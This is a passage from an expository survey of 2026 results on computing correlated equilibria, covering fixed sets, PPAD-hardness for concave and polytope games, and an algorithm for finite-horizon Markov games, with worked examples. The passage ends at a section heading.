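A contraction is a map that shrinks the distance between any two points to at most 1 − γ times what it was, for some γ > 0. By Banach's theorem, it has exactly one fixed point x*. In the imitation game for a contraction, the mediator has to recommend x* to player 1 every time. Suppose x is the recommended point furthest from x*. It is a weighted average of images, and each image is at most 1 − γ times as far from x* as the point it came from, which is itself no further from x* than x is. So the distance from x to x* is at most 1 − γ times itself, and must be zero.

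This works for any norm (a way of measuring distance), even though the players' payoffs use the Euclidean norm. The choice of norm matters because the ellipsoid method quickly finds the fixed point of a contraction in the Euclidean norm, while no polynomial-time algorithm is known for contractions in general. The general problem includes solving simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon studied in 1992. In these games, two players and chance move a token around a graph. An algorithm that finds correlated equilibria of two-player concave games with quadratic payoffs in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε) would therefore also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time.

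In an ε-correlated equilibrium, a player who moves from the recommended point to the average target gains the squared distance between them, so the average distance is at most √ε for each player. Anagnostides and colleagues deduce that player 1's recommendations lie within 2√ε/γ of x* on average. Repeatedly applying f also approaches x*, taking about 1/γ steps to improve the accuracy by a constant factor, which is slow only if γ is tiny. The reduction is therefore informative only for γ such as 2^(−100), and ε must then be exponentially small too.

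The evidence was also weaker than PPAD-hardness. Finding the fixed point of a contraction is in both PPAD and PLS, a class of local search problems, and few theorists expect a problem in both classes to be PPAD-complete. A 2025 algorithm finds the fixed point after evaluating f at only polynomially many points, although it needs exponential time to choose each one. Contractions therefore could not give an exponential lower bound on the number of evaluations.

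### Fixed sets

In October, Anagnostides and colleagues introduced the term "fixed set" for what the imitation game produces for a general map f. A fixed set of f is a finite, non-empty set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. A single fixed point is a fixed set, and so is a cycle, since each of its points is the image of another. For example, the map 1 − x swaps 0.2 and 0.8, so these two points form a fixed set. The pair 3/8 and 5/8 is a fixed set of the earlier map but not a cycle. The map sends these points to 0 and 1, and each point is a weighted average of those images, since 3/8 = 5/8 · 0 + 3/8 · 1 and 5/8 = 3/8 · 0 + 5/8 · 1.

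The weights in an ε-fixed set define a Markov chain on its points. When points are drawn from the chain's stationary distribution, the average distance between a point and its weighted average of images is at most ε. The points that the mediator recommends to player 1 in an ε-correlated equilibrium of the imitation game form a 2√ε-fixed set.

An equivalent description uses distributions. A distribution is an ε-convex expected fixed point of f if the average of Q(x) − Q(f(x)) is at most ε for every convex function Q whose slope is nowhere more than 1. The expected fixed points used in algorithms for Φ-equilibria need to satisfy this condition only for linear Q, which is much weaker. If f sends every point to 1/2, a coin toss between 0 and 1 is an expected fixed point, because x and f(x) both average 1/2. But it fails the convex condition for Q(x) = |x − 1/2|, and neither 0 nor 1 is an average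 of images. Expected fixed points can be found in polynomial time, but finding fixed sets is PPAD-hard when their size is limited.

### From a fixed set back to a fixed point

The reduction starts from Aviad Rubinstein's theorem that there are constants L and δ such that it is PPAD-hard to find a point that a map f moves by at most δ, even if f stretches distances by at most a factor of L. The reduction has to turn f into another map g so that any small fixed set of g yields such a point.

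Cycles are easy to deal with. Replace f by the shrunken map

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

which moves each point only a fraction α of the way towards its image and has the same fixed points as f. Along a cycle of k points, consecutive points are now at most α apart, so the whole cycle has diameter at most kα. The displacements f(x) − x around the cycle add up to zero, because the cycle returns to where it started. But the points are so close together that all the displacements are nearly the same, so each one must be nearly zero. More exactly, f moves each point of the cycle by at most (L + 1)kα. With L = 2 and k = 100, α = 1/30,000 brings this down to 0.01. In the case of 1 − x, any α below 1 removes every cycle except the fixed point 1/2.

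Shrinking does not work for general fixed sets. The points 3/8 and 5/8, a quarter of the interval apart, remain a fixed set of f_α for every α, if the weights change with α. Each point's weight on the other point's image is 3/8 at α = 1 and about 0.0146 at α = 0.01.

The reduction uses several values of α at once. The map g acts on r copies of the cube and applies f with a different α to each one:

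g(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ʳ⁾) = (f_α₁(x⁽¹⁾), …, f_αᵣ(x⁽ʳ⁾)).

A fixed set of g is a fixed set on every copy, and the weights have to be the same on all of them.

With the map from the table and the two values α = 1 and α = 0.01, the shared weights guarantee that at least one of the two copies contains a point that f barely moves. If each point puts weight 3/8 on the other's image, the gap between the two points must be a quarter of the gap between their images. At α = 0.01 the map stretches gaps by at most 3%, so the gap must be zero and the two points coincide at a fixed point. If the weight is instead 0.0146, each point puts more than 98% of its weight on its own image, so on the copy with α = 1, f moves each point by at most 0.0146.

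For k points, the weights can be far more complicated, and someone could try to tune them to all r values of α at once. The proof limits this with an entropy argument. The Markov chain starts at a random point and stops with probability t before each step, so it takes about 1/t steps. The entropy of the endpoint, given the starting point, measures how many different points the chain may have reached. It is 0 if the chain doesn't move, it never decreases on average as the walk gets longer, and it can't exceed ln k. The proof compares r + 1 walk lengths, starting with zero steps, each much longer than the one before. Between at least one pair of consecutive lengths, the entropy must rise by at most (ln k)/r.

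Each length after the first belongs to one value of α. Take the α for the longer of the two walks just found.

1. The shorter walk takes far fewer than 1/α steps. Each step changes the expected position by at most α, so the expected position stays close to the start. Because the chain is in its stationary distribution, the individual endpoints are then also close to the start on average.
2. The longer walk reaches hardly any new points, since the entropy barely rises. Its endpoints are therefore close together too.
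3. The longer walk takes 64/(δα) steps. If f displaced the visited points by D on average, the expected position would drift by about α · D at each step, or 64D/δ in total. The cube has diameter 1, so D is a small fraction of δ.
4. The points are close together, so their displacements are nearly equal. Since the average displacement is small, so is each one, and f moves some point of the set by less than δ.

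An algorithm can find that point by testing every point of the set on every copy. Anagnostides and colleagues had worked on fixed sets for most of a year and could handle only sets of constant size in low dimensions. GPT-6 Astra then produced the argument with several values of α, and they simplified it.

If the fixed set has at most K points, the number of copies r only has to be proportional to log K. The values of α are powers 1/b, 1/b², …, 1/bʳ of a constant b, so the smallest value and the accuracy the reduction needs are both fixed powers of 1/K. With a bound proportional to k instead of ln k, the accuracy would have to be exponentially small in K. But the exponent in the fixed power is so large that even for L = 1, δ = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the formulas in the proof give 563,200 copies and a required accuracy of about 10^(−4,400,000). The theorem describes what happens as games grow without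 limit and has no bearing on any particular game that a computer could store.

### The limit on the support comes first

The October theorems all begin with a limit on the length of the list. For every C ≥ 1 there is a c > 0 for which the following hold:

- It is PPAD-hard to find a d^(−c)-fixed set with at most d^C points, given a Lipschitz map on [0,1]^d that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.
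- It is PPAD-hard to find a d^(−c)-correlated equilibrium with at most d^C profiles in its support. This is true even for two-player concave games on [0,1]^d in which each payoff is quadratic in the player's own strategy.
- In the same games, any randomised algorithm that finds such an equilibrium with probability at least 2/3, and learns about the payoffs only by asking for their values at chosen profiles, needs 2^(Ω(d/log d)) queries in the worst case. Here Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent.

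The query bound is unconditional. It follows from an older theorem that finding an approximate fixed point of a map in d₀ dimensions takes a number of evaluations exponential in d₀. The reduction produces a game of dimension about d₀ log d₀, and answering one payoff query takes about log d₀ evaluations of the original map.

The theorem rules out any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), unless PPAD equals P. At ε = d^(−c), log(1/ε) equals c · log d, so for large d such an algorithm could list at most d^C profiles, for some C that does not depend on c, and the theorem applies to that C.

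An FPTAS is different because its running time may grow like 1/ε, which is d^c. Since c depends on C, an FPTAS can output a list longer than d^C for every choice of C, and then the theorem does not exclude it. For fixed sets, an FPTAS exists. Applying f repeatedly also gives approximate expected fixed points, because the average of Q(x) − Q(f(x)) over m such points telescopes to (Q(x₁) − Q(x_{m+1}))/m, which is at most 1/m for every convex Q with slope at most 1. So about 1/ε points are enough. If d = 1,000, C = 2 and c were 6, this method would need 10^18 points, while the theorem covers lists of at most a million. c also has to be larger than C, because otherwise iterating f would solve the hard problem.

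The proof makes c proportional to C, so it excludes running times like d^a/ε^β if β is below a certain tiny constant. It leaves open whether correlated equilibria have an FPTAS with a larger β. The FPTAS for fixed sets does not settle this, because a fixed set does not always come from an equilibrium of the imitation game. For example, the map 1 − x swaps 0.2 and 0.8, but no equilibrium recommends exactly these two points to player 1. Player 2's recommendations would all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so player 1 would obey "0.2" only if y is 0.2 whenever x is 0.2. But player 2 would obey "0.2" only if x is 0.8 whenever y is 0.2.

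The problem stays hard, under randomised reductions, when a sampling program replaces the list. If the program samples from a distribution with at most K profiles in its support and the accuracy is a suitable power of 1/K, then two independent samples contain an approximate fixed point on some copy with probability at least 3/4. The hardness holds even for K = 2^d, although the accuracy must then be exponentially small.

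The same bounds apply to finding a Nash equilibrium or a mixture of Nash equilibria, since both are correlated equilibria.

### Linear payoffs on a larger polytope

A game tree is closer to a polytope game, whose payoffs are linear, than to a game with concave quadratic payoffs. In the imitation game, player 1's payoff contains 2xy − x² − y² for each coordinate. The product 2xy is linear in each player's number, and player 1 can't affect y², so −x² is the only term that prevents a reduction to linear payoffs.

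Restricting x to a fine grid of values would remove the curve, but the number of grid points would grow with 1/ε. The accuracy ε must shrink as the limit on the support grows, and that limit is a power of the length of the game's description. A longer description therefore requires a finer grid.

Anagnostides and colleagues instead give the player extra variables, and charge the player a linear cost t that stands for x². The extra variables w₁, …, w_m lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

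w₁ ≤ 2x, w₁ ≤ 2(1 − x), w₂ ≤ 2w₁, w₂ ≤ 2(1 − w₁), and so on,

t ≥ x − w₁/4 − w₂/16 − … − w_m/4^m.

A player who wants t to be small makes each w as large as possible. Raising w₁ may force later variables down, but t still falls overall. For x = 0.3, the best choice is w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0.8 and w₃ = 0.4. The lowest possible t is 0.15 with one extra variable, 0.10 with two and 0.09375 with three, while x² is 0.09. Each variable folds the interval once more and doubles the number of straight pieces that approximate the curve, so the error falls by a factor of four. Fifty variables and a hundred folding inequalities bring the error below 10^(−30).

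Player 2's target f(x) must also become linear in each player's strategy. The proof starts from a hard map whose coordinates are polynomials of constant degree and assigns the factors of each product to different players. For example, it replaces x² in the payoff with z₁z₂, where two new players choose z₁ and z₂ and try to imitate x.

The mediator could defeat this by telling the new players less than it tells player 1. If x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and both copies always hear 1/2, each copy is making its best guess, but z₁z₂ is 1/4 while x² averages 1/2. To prevent this, the game also rewards player 1 for matching the copies. In the example, when player 1 hears 1, it would expect the copies to play 1/2 and move towards 1/2. In general, if x equals the average of z given x, and z equals the average of x given z, then x and z are equal. Player 1 still has to imitate y, so its payoff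 puts a large weight M on matching each copy and a weight of 1 on matching y. This keeps the average squared distance between x and the copies to about 1/M.

The theorem covers polytope games with a constant number of players, where N is the length of the game's description. For every C ≥ 1, finding an ε-correlated equilibrium with at most N^C profiles in its support is PPAD-hard when ε = 2^(−poly(N)). If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, it is also PPAD-hard when ε = N^(−c), for some c > 0 that depends on C. In the other direction, every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that the problem for polytope games is PPAD-complete.

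### Why the polytopes are not trees

The theorem does not apply to game trees, because no player in a tree has this strategy set. With one fold, the allowed pairs (x, w₁) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1). In a tree, every corner of a player's polytope is a pure strategy, whose path probabilities are all 0 or 1, so no corner can have x = 1/2.

A tree could still imitate the curve by offering a separate action for each grid point, such as the values 0, 1/2 and 1 at costs of 0, 1/4 and 1, but it would then need about as many leaves as the curve has straight pieces. Plotting all of a player's strategies with x on one axis and the cost on the other gives a polygon, because both are linear in the path probabilities. At a choice between actions, this polygon is the convex hull of the polygons for each action, and at an observation it is the sum of the polygons for each outcome.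 Neither step creates more corners than the parts had in total, so the polygon has at most as many corners as the tree has leaves. Fifty folds give 2^50 pieces, which would require a tree with about 10^15 leaves, while the polytope needs only a few hundred inequalities.

### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The two accuracies in the theorem for polytope games come from the hard problem that the proof starts with, which concerns generalised circuits. A generalised circuit is a network of gates, each of which adds, subtracts, copies, scales or compares values between 0 and 1. The network may contain loops, so a value can depend on itself. Finding values that are consistent with every gate up to a constant tolerance τ is PPAD-complete. For instance, a gate that outputs 1 minus its own output has to output about 1/2.

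The reduction turns the circuit into a map f with one coordinate for each of its d gates. Since the distance is an average over coordinates, a point that f moves by only 0.01 may still have a few coordinates that are completely wrong. To ensure that every gate is consistent, the proof needs δ proportional to 1/d. The number of copies r then grows like d², and the accuracy becomes exponentially small in r.

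Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that the circuit problem stays PPAD-hard even if a constant fraction of the gates may fail. They named the conjecture after the probabilistically checkable proofs (PCP) theorem, a similar result about NP. If the conjecture holds with up to 1% of the gates failing, for example, δ can be a constant, r is proportional to log d, and inverse-polynomial accuracy is enough.

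OpenAI had announced a proof of the conjecture by the time the October paper appeared. Anagnostides and colleagues mention the proof in a footnote but don't say whether it was checked in the proof assistant Lean, and they keep their theorem conditional until human experts have verified the proof. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, listed Lean proofs among them for the unique games conjecture and for faster matrix multiplication, but did not mention PCP-for-PPAD.

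Because the conjecture has been proved, the hardness of polytope games at inverse-polynomial accuracy needs no extra assumption. A polynomial-time algorithm would have to either have errors that shrink more slowly than some power of 1/N or output lists longer than N^C. The theorem for exponentially small errors does not depend on the conjecture. The results for concave games do not depend on it either, because a general map f need not be a polynomial of low degree.

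### Fewer deviation rules in concave games

Limiting the deviation rules also makes equilibria easier to compute in concave games, but it helps less than it does with linear payoffs. Anagnostides and colleagues determined the complexity for families of rules of polynomial dimension. The table assumes a constant number of players, and "fast" means time polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

| Rules that players may use | Linear payoffs | Payoffs quadratic in own strategy | Any concave payoffs |
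|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rules | fast | fast | fast |
| Family of polynomial dimension | fast | fast | FPTAS, but a fast algorithm would solve contractions |
| All rules | PPAD-hard for polytope games with a limited support | PPAD-hard with a limited support | PPAD-hard with a limited support |

The 2024 algorithm of Daskalakis and others already works for linear rules, because it finds a true fixed point of the rule, where applying the rule gains nothing under any payoff function.

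Expected fixed points are enough for nonlinear rules if payoffs are linear, but the average of a concave payoff u also depends on how spread out the strategies are. The gain from a rule φ is the average of u(φ(x)) − u(x). To keep this small for every concave u, the player needs a convex expected fixed point of φ, and finding one is hard by the October theorem.

Applying φ repeatedly still gives an FPTAS, because the gain telescopes for every concave u simultaneously. This is too slow for exponentially small errors, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that probably no algorithm is fast enough. They take a contraction f under some norm ‖·‖ and give the two players the payoffs −‖x − y‖ and −‖y − f(x)‖. Each player's only deviation rule is to apply f to the recommended point.

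The terms ‖y − f(x)‖ cancel when we add the two players' gains from this rule, leaving the average of ‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖. This average is at most 2ε in an ε-equilibrium. It is also at least γ times the average of ‖x − y‖, because f shrinks distances, so x and y are within 2ε/γ of each other on average. Player 2's own condition then implies that f moves y by at most ε(1 + 4/γ) on average, so the equilibrium contains an approximate fixed point of the contraction. A pair of rules like this would pose no difficulty if the payoffs were linear.

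The payoff function plays the same part here as the norm does for contractions. Φ-equilibria are easy when payoffs are quadratic in the player's own strategy, just as contractions are easy in the Euclidean norm. The May paper proved the quadratic case, and the November version extends it to concave payoffs that are polynomials of any fixed degree. The algorithm nests a third ellipsoid search inside the two that Zhang and colleagues use for linear payoffs. The middle search finds a distribution under which a given rule isn't profitable for any payoff of the allowed degree. The innermost search either solves a small optimisation problem for a candidate payoff or shows that the candidate is not concave.

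All of these algorithms for nonlinear payoffs need the number of players to be constant. Each player's randomised strategy is a list of points, so if n players have ten points each, an expected payoff is a sum over 10^n profiles. Replacing each list by its average avoids this sum, but it gives the right answer only when payoffs are linear in every player's strategy. For nonlinear payoffs, random sampling can still estimate the expected payoffs well enough for an FPTAS.

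## October 2026: an efficient algorithm for Markov games with few players

Despite the hardness results for polytope games, some games with exponentially many strategies have efficient algorithms. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes an ε-NFCE of any finite-horizon Markov game with a fixed number of players, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the game's description. Apart from special cases such as zero-sum games, the best earlier algorithms for games with exponentially many strategies were the learning methods of 2023, whose running time is exponential in 1/ε.

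### Games that move from state to state

A finite-horizon Markov game lasts H stages. In each stage, the players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine each player's reward for that stage and the probabilities of the next state. A player's payoff is the sum of the rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the whole history, so the only thing a player doesn't know is what the others are choosing at that moment.

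Suppose two firms each set a high or a low price every month for a year. Demand is strong or weak each month, with probabilities that depend on the previous month's demand and prices. Each of the 24 combinations of month and demand needs a small table of rewards and transition probabilities, so fewer than 300 numbers describe the game. A firm that looks only at the month and the current demand has 2^24 plans, about 17 million. If a firm can react to everything that has happened so far, a full plan sets a price for each of about 20 billion possible histories, and a game tree would need at least that many positions.

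Most earlier work on Markov games used weaker notions, similar to the EFCE, in which the mediator gives advice one stage at a time. In an NFCE, by contrast, each firm receives its December advice in January and may use it to choose its January action. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) studies a weaker notion in which a deviation can depend only on the history and the current recommendation. The players learn such an equilibrium separately by playing the game, and the number of plays they need grows with the square of the largest number of actions instead of exponentially with the number of players.

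### Why average payoffs are not enough

Backward induction is the obvious method for a game with a last stage. It finds a correlated equilibrium for each state of the last stage and records the players' average payoffs as that state's values. It then adds those values to the rewards of the previous stage, solves that stage, and repeats this until it reaches the first stage.

Anagnostides and colleagues show with a two-stage game that this fails for NFCEs. Player 1 first chooses whether to stop and receive 5/4 or to enter the second stage, where both players play "Bach or Stravinsky":

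| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A mediator who tosses a fair coin between the two matching combinations gives player 1 an average of 3/2, and neither player can gain by disobeying within this stage. Since 3/2 is more than 5/4, by backward induction, player 1 should enter. This is optimal if player 1 hears the second recommendation only after entering. But an NFCE mediator reveals at the start whether the plan is "enter, then Bach" or "enter, then Stravinsky". If it is "enter, then Stravinsky", player 1 expects only 1 from entering and gains 1/4 by stopping and taking 5/4 instead. This happens half of the time, so the deviation gains 1/8 on average.

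### Constant-expectation equilibria

The remedy is to make sure that a recommendation tells players nothing about how well they will do. In a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, there is a number vᵢ for each player i such that the player expects vᵢ from obeying, whatever the recommendation:

Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − vᵢ] = 0 for every recommended sᵢ,

where the sum runs over all s₋ᵢ. The obedience inequalities must hold as before.

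Sorin (1998), in *Distribution equilibrium I*, introduced the idea to describe populations of interacting types. A type that did better than another would grow as a share of the population, so a stable population needs equal payoffs. Heller (2010), in *Sequential Correlated Equilibria in Stopping Games*, gave the concept its current name and applied it to games with many stages in which players can communicate only before the start. Heller adds that a player who receives an unfavorable recommendation from a mediator may be able to insist on restarting the mediation, but has no reason to if all recommendations are equally good.

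Every Nash equilibrium meets the condition, because all the strategies a player uses in it have the same expected payoff. But the condition can rule out attractive lotteries. In Chicken, the lottery with equal weights on the three combinations without a crash fails the condition, because it gives a driver 4 after "yield" and 7 after "dare". Row's obedience inequality a ≤ 2b limits the expected payoff after "yield" to (2 · 6 + 2)/3 = 4⅔. So if both drivers sometimes yield, a constant-expectation equilibrium gives neither of them more than the random Nash equilibrium.

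In other games, the mediator can still help. Sorin and Heller both use a 1978 example by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, which amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 3, the loser gets 1 and both players get 0 for a tie.

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random and expect 4/3. Suppose instead that a mediator picks uniformly among the six combinations without a tie. If player 1 hears "rock", player 2 is equally likely to play paper or scissors, so rock gives 2 on average, paper gives 1/2 and scissors give 3/2. The game is symmetric, so both players expect exactly 2 after every recommendation. If player 1 could stop before this game and take 3/2, they would still play with the mediator, even if they already knew their advice, because they expect 2. They would stop if the Nash equilibrium were played, because they would expect only 4/3.

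### Guessing the values

A single linear program can't find a constant-expectation equilibrium, because the condition multiplies two unknowns, vᵢ and the probabilities. The solutions also don't form a convex set. In "Bach or Stravinsky", for example, each of the two matching combinations satisfies the condition, but a coin toss between them does not.

Anagnostides and colleagues guess the values instead. For each player i, they try every multiple of ε between 0 and 1 as a lower limit ℓᵢ and require player i's payoff after every recommendation to lie between ℓᵢ and ℓᵢ + ε. Once the limits are fixed, all conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find a solution or show that there is none. Some guess must succeed, because the game has a Nash equilibrium and each player's payoff in it lies in one of these intervals. With two players and ε = 0.01, there are 101² = 10,201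 guesses.

The whole algorithm for Markov games then works as follows.

1. Set η = ε/H, and let every state after the last stage have the value 0.
2. Go through the stages from last to first. At each state, form a table game in which a player's payoff is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state.
3. Use the guessing method with η in place of ε to find a constant-expectation equilibrium of this table game. Record the successful limits ℓᵢ as the state's values.
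4. When every state has a lottery, the mediator draws one combination of actions for each state, independently across states, and tells each player their own actions for all of them.

To see why the players obey, consider a player who has heard a complete plan. The draws are independent, so the advice for one state doesn't help the player predict what the others will do in another. The history doesn't help either, because the game never returns to the same state in the same stage. The player therefore faces a Markov decision process, the single-player version of a Markov game, in which the others' behaviour is a source of randomness.

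In the last stage, obeying earns at least ℓᵢ, and no alternative earns more than ℓᵢ + η. One stage earlier, an alternative can gain at most η in the current stage, plus at most η over the recorded values from the last stage. The bound on the gain grows by η per stage, so over the whole game it is Hη = ε.

This guarantee is stronger than an ε-NFCE requires. Whichever plan is recommended to a player, they can gain at most ε by deviating, and the same bound holds from every state onwards, including states that play rarely reaches. The 2023 learning algorithms bound only the average gain.

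### Running time

The algorithm takes time S · (AH/ε)^O(n), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the game's numbers. S is the number of combinations of a stage and a state, A is the largest number of actions available to any player in a state, and n is the number of players. For the two firms with ε = 0.12, η is 0.01, and the algorithm solves at most 24 · 10,201 (about 245,000) linear programs with four unknowns each. Halving ε roughly quadruples that number.

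With ten firms, however, there would be about 10^20 guesses for each state. The method also needs a full description of the game and one computer to solve all of it, whereas the players in Song and colleagues' work learn separately.

The algorithm outputs a small table of probabilities for each state. For the two firms, the 24 tables can describe a lottery over as many as 4^24 profiles, about 280 trillion, so the algorithm returns a program that samples from the lottery instead of an explicit list. Anyone can still use the tables to find what a given plan implies about the other player in each state, and then compute the best deviation by backward induction.

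### A tester who detects unequal payoffs

Conversely, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if the mediator draws the advice for different states independently, any method for finding ε-NFCEs of Markov games can also find constant-expectation equilibria.

Any game G with n players and payoffs between 0 and 1 can be extended by adding a tester. Chance picks one of G's n players to play matching pennies with the tester. Each of the two chooses heads or tails. The player gets 2 if the choices match, and the tester gets 2 if they differ. If the player chose heads, all n players then play G; otherwise the game ends.

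Let v be the chosen player's average payoff in G, and p the probability that the tester picks heads. Without information about G, the player expects 2p + v from heads and 2(1 − p) from tails. The player must pick heads half of the time, or the tester could profit by predicting the choice. Both options must therefore be equally good, so p = (2 − v)/4. But a player who expects more than v from G after seeing the advice for G will prefer heads, and one who expects less will prefer tails.

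For example, let G be "Bach or Stravinsky" with all payoffs halved, and let the mediator toss a coin between the matching combinations. Then v = 3/4 and p = 5/16. Tails gives player 1 an expected 11/8. Heads gives 13/8 if the advice for G is "Bach" and 9/8 if it is "Stravinsky". Player 1 therefore averages 12/8 by choosing heads after "Bach" and tails after "Stravinsky", but only 11/8 by following the mediator. Only a constant-expectation equilibrium of G removes this gain. More precisely, if ε is at most 1/(16n), the lottery that an ε-NFCE uses for G allows no player to gain more than 16ε by deviating, and each player's expected payoff differs from a constant by at most 16nε on average over the recommendations.

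The proof fails if the mediator may correlate its advice across states. In the same example, the mediator could tell the chosen player to pick heads exactly when the coin toss for G favours that player. The tester still faces heads half the time and can't predict when. A player with favourable advice for G prefers heads and one with unfavourable advice prefers tails, so everyone obeys. This is an exact NFCE, although its lottery for G gives each player 1 after one recommendation and 1/2 after the other.

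### Two hardness proofs

Since constant-expectation equilibria don't form a convex set, the main obstacle to proving correlated equilibria PPAD-hard is absent here. Anagnostides and colleagues prove two hardness results, with help from versions of GPT on some of the lower bounds. (The idea behind the algorithm was their own.)

The first concerns polymatrix games with many players, in which each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. The ellipsoid method can efficiently find an ordinary correlated equilibrium of such a game. Finding a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even if the players' payoffs may vary by a constant ε < 1/24 on average and deviations may gain any constant amount below (1 − 24ε)²/96.

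The proof starts from the problem of finding approximate Nash equilibria of these games, which is PPAD-hard for any constant error below 1/12. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas and Hollender, 2022) began the line of work that led to this bound by introducing an intermediate problem for such hardness proofs. Let d be a player's advantage from action 1 over action 0, given what the neighbours do. In the new game, the player's payoff is 1/2 + d/4 for action 0 and 1/2 + d/2 for action 1, apart from a small adjustment that depends on ε. The player still prefers action 1 exactly when d is positive.

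Suppose the mediator sometimes recommends each action. Obedience requires d to average at most 0 after "0" and at least 0 after "1". Equal payoffs require a quarter of the average after "0" to equal half of the average after "1", so both averages must be 0, and the player is indifferent between the actions after either recommendation. In a polymatrix game, a player's expected payoff from a fixed action depends only on each neighbour's own probabilities. So if the players drew their actions independently, with the same individual probabilities, they would be in a Nash equilibrium.

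The other proof concerns two-player table games at exponentially small error. It uses the rank of a game, which is the rank of the matrix of the two players' total payoffs. Zero-sum games have rank zero. In a game of rank two, the total payoff when player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b has the form

f₁(a) · g₁(b) + f₂(a) · g₂(b).

We can add a very large multiple of g₁(b) to player 1's payoff, and of f₂(a) to player 2's, without affecting anyone's incentives, because each bonus depends only on the other player's action. But if player 1's payoff has to be the same after every recommendation, player 1 can learn almost nothing about g₁(b) from the recommendations. Similarly, player 2 learns almost nothing about f₂(a). The average of each product and the total payoff are then nearly the same as if the players drew their actions independently.

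In any correlated equilibrium, each player gets at least as much as the best fixed action would earn against the other's overall probabilities. The players' total payoff from independent play must therefore be nearly as large as the sum of their best-reply payoffs, which is possible only if both are playing near-best replies. Each bonus handles one product, so this argument does not directly extend to rank three.

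Hardness is better established for rank three than for rank two. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2014) proved that exact Nash equilibria are hard to find from rank three upwards, although Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald had already found an FPTAS for every fixed rank. The rank-two result comes from an unpublished 2016 manuscript by Xi Chen, Mihalis Yannakakis and two others, and researchers still described it as a claim when *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) appeared. Constant-expectation equilibria of two-player games have the same unusual combination of an FPTAS and hardness at exponentially small error.

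### What carries over to Markov games

The tester turns both results into hardness results for NFCEs of Markov games with only two stages, but with worse parameters. The tester is an additional player, so the two-player result becomes a three-player result. Chance picks each player with probability only 1/n, so a mistake in the advice to one player has little effect on expected payoffs, and the constant error in the polymatrix result becomes 1/(3072n).

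| | Constant-expectation equilibrium of one game | NFCE of a Markov game, independent advice across states | NFCE of a Markov game, any advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of players, inverse-polynomial error | FPTAS | FPTAS | FPTAS |
| Two players, exponentially small error | PPAD-hard | open | open |
| Three players, exponentially small error | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | open |
| Many players | PPAD-hard at constant error | PPAD-hard at error 1/(3072n) | open |

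The last column is the relevant one for the original question because an NFCE mediator can link the advice for different states. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that such links might lead to an efficient algorithm for many players.

The algorithm also depends on the game having a last stage. In games that go on forever, with later rewards counting for less, researchers often look for stationary strategies, which use the same rule whenever a state recurs. A state's value can then depend on itself, so backward induction has nowhere to start. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding even a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard for two players at constant error. In that proof, one of the two players controls each state, but *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness to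 games in which the same player controls every transition. Foster and colleagues proved a hardness result for finite horizons, but it concerns mixtures of a few product distributions, which this algorithm does not produce.

### Private information

The algorithm also applies to game trees in which the only hidden information is what other players are choosing at the same moment. Such a tree is a Markov game whose states are the points at which the players move together, so it has an FPTAS for NFCEs when the number of players is fixed.

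Private cards break the method in two places. In the hundred-card game, player 2's best reply to a bet and player 1's best bets depend on each other, so the algorithm can't solve any part of the game first. Anagnostides and colleagues call this the basic difficulty.

The independent draws are also a problem. In a Markov game, the mediator can draw all the actions for a state together, and none of them is needed in any other state. In the hundred-card game, player 2 has to make the same move whichever card player 1 holds. If the mediator correlates that move with the advice for each card separately, player 1 can compare the advice for all hundred cards and work out what player 2 will do, as in the Bayesian game where the player counts the Bs. When Cheval and colleagues showed the following month that the exact problem is in PPAD, it was still not known whether even two-player trees have an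 FPTAS for NFCEs.

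## November 2026: game trees and the class PPAD

The October hardness proof uses polytopes that no small tree can produce, and the algorithm for Markov games fails when players hold private cards. In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues proved two theorems about game trees. Finding an exact NFCE of a tree with perfect recall is in PPAD for any number of players. For two players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the mediator's list is limited to a prescribed number of profiles that grows with the square of the tree's size. They used GPT-6.2 Astra interactively to explore and derive the results, and they describe the paper as a draft that they will refine.

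For two players, the first theorem was close to known results, because every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE and finding an exact one was already known to be in PPAD. This argument fails with three or more players, since some games have only Nash equilibria with irrational probabilities.

An approximate Nash equilibrium may not help in finding an exact one. With three or more players, strategies from which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating may be far from every exact Nash equilibrium, unless ε is so small that writing it down takes exponentially many digits. Etessami proved this with Mihalis Yannakakis and recalls it in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014). Correlated equilibria are easier to correct because the obedience inequalities are linear. Cheval and colleagues therefore start from an approximate Nash equilibrium and adjust its probabilities until it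 is an exact correlated equilibrium, which is usually no longer a Nash equilibrium.

### A very precise Nash equilibrium

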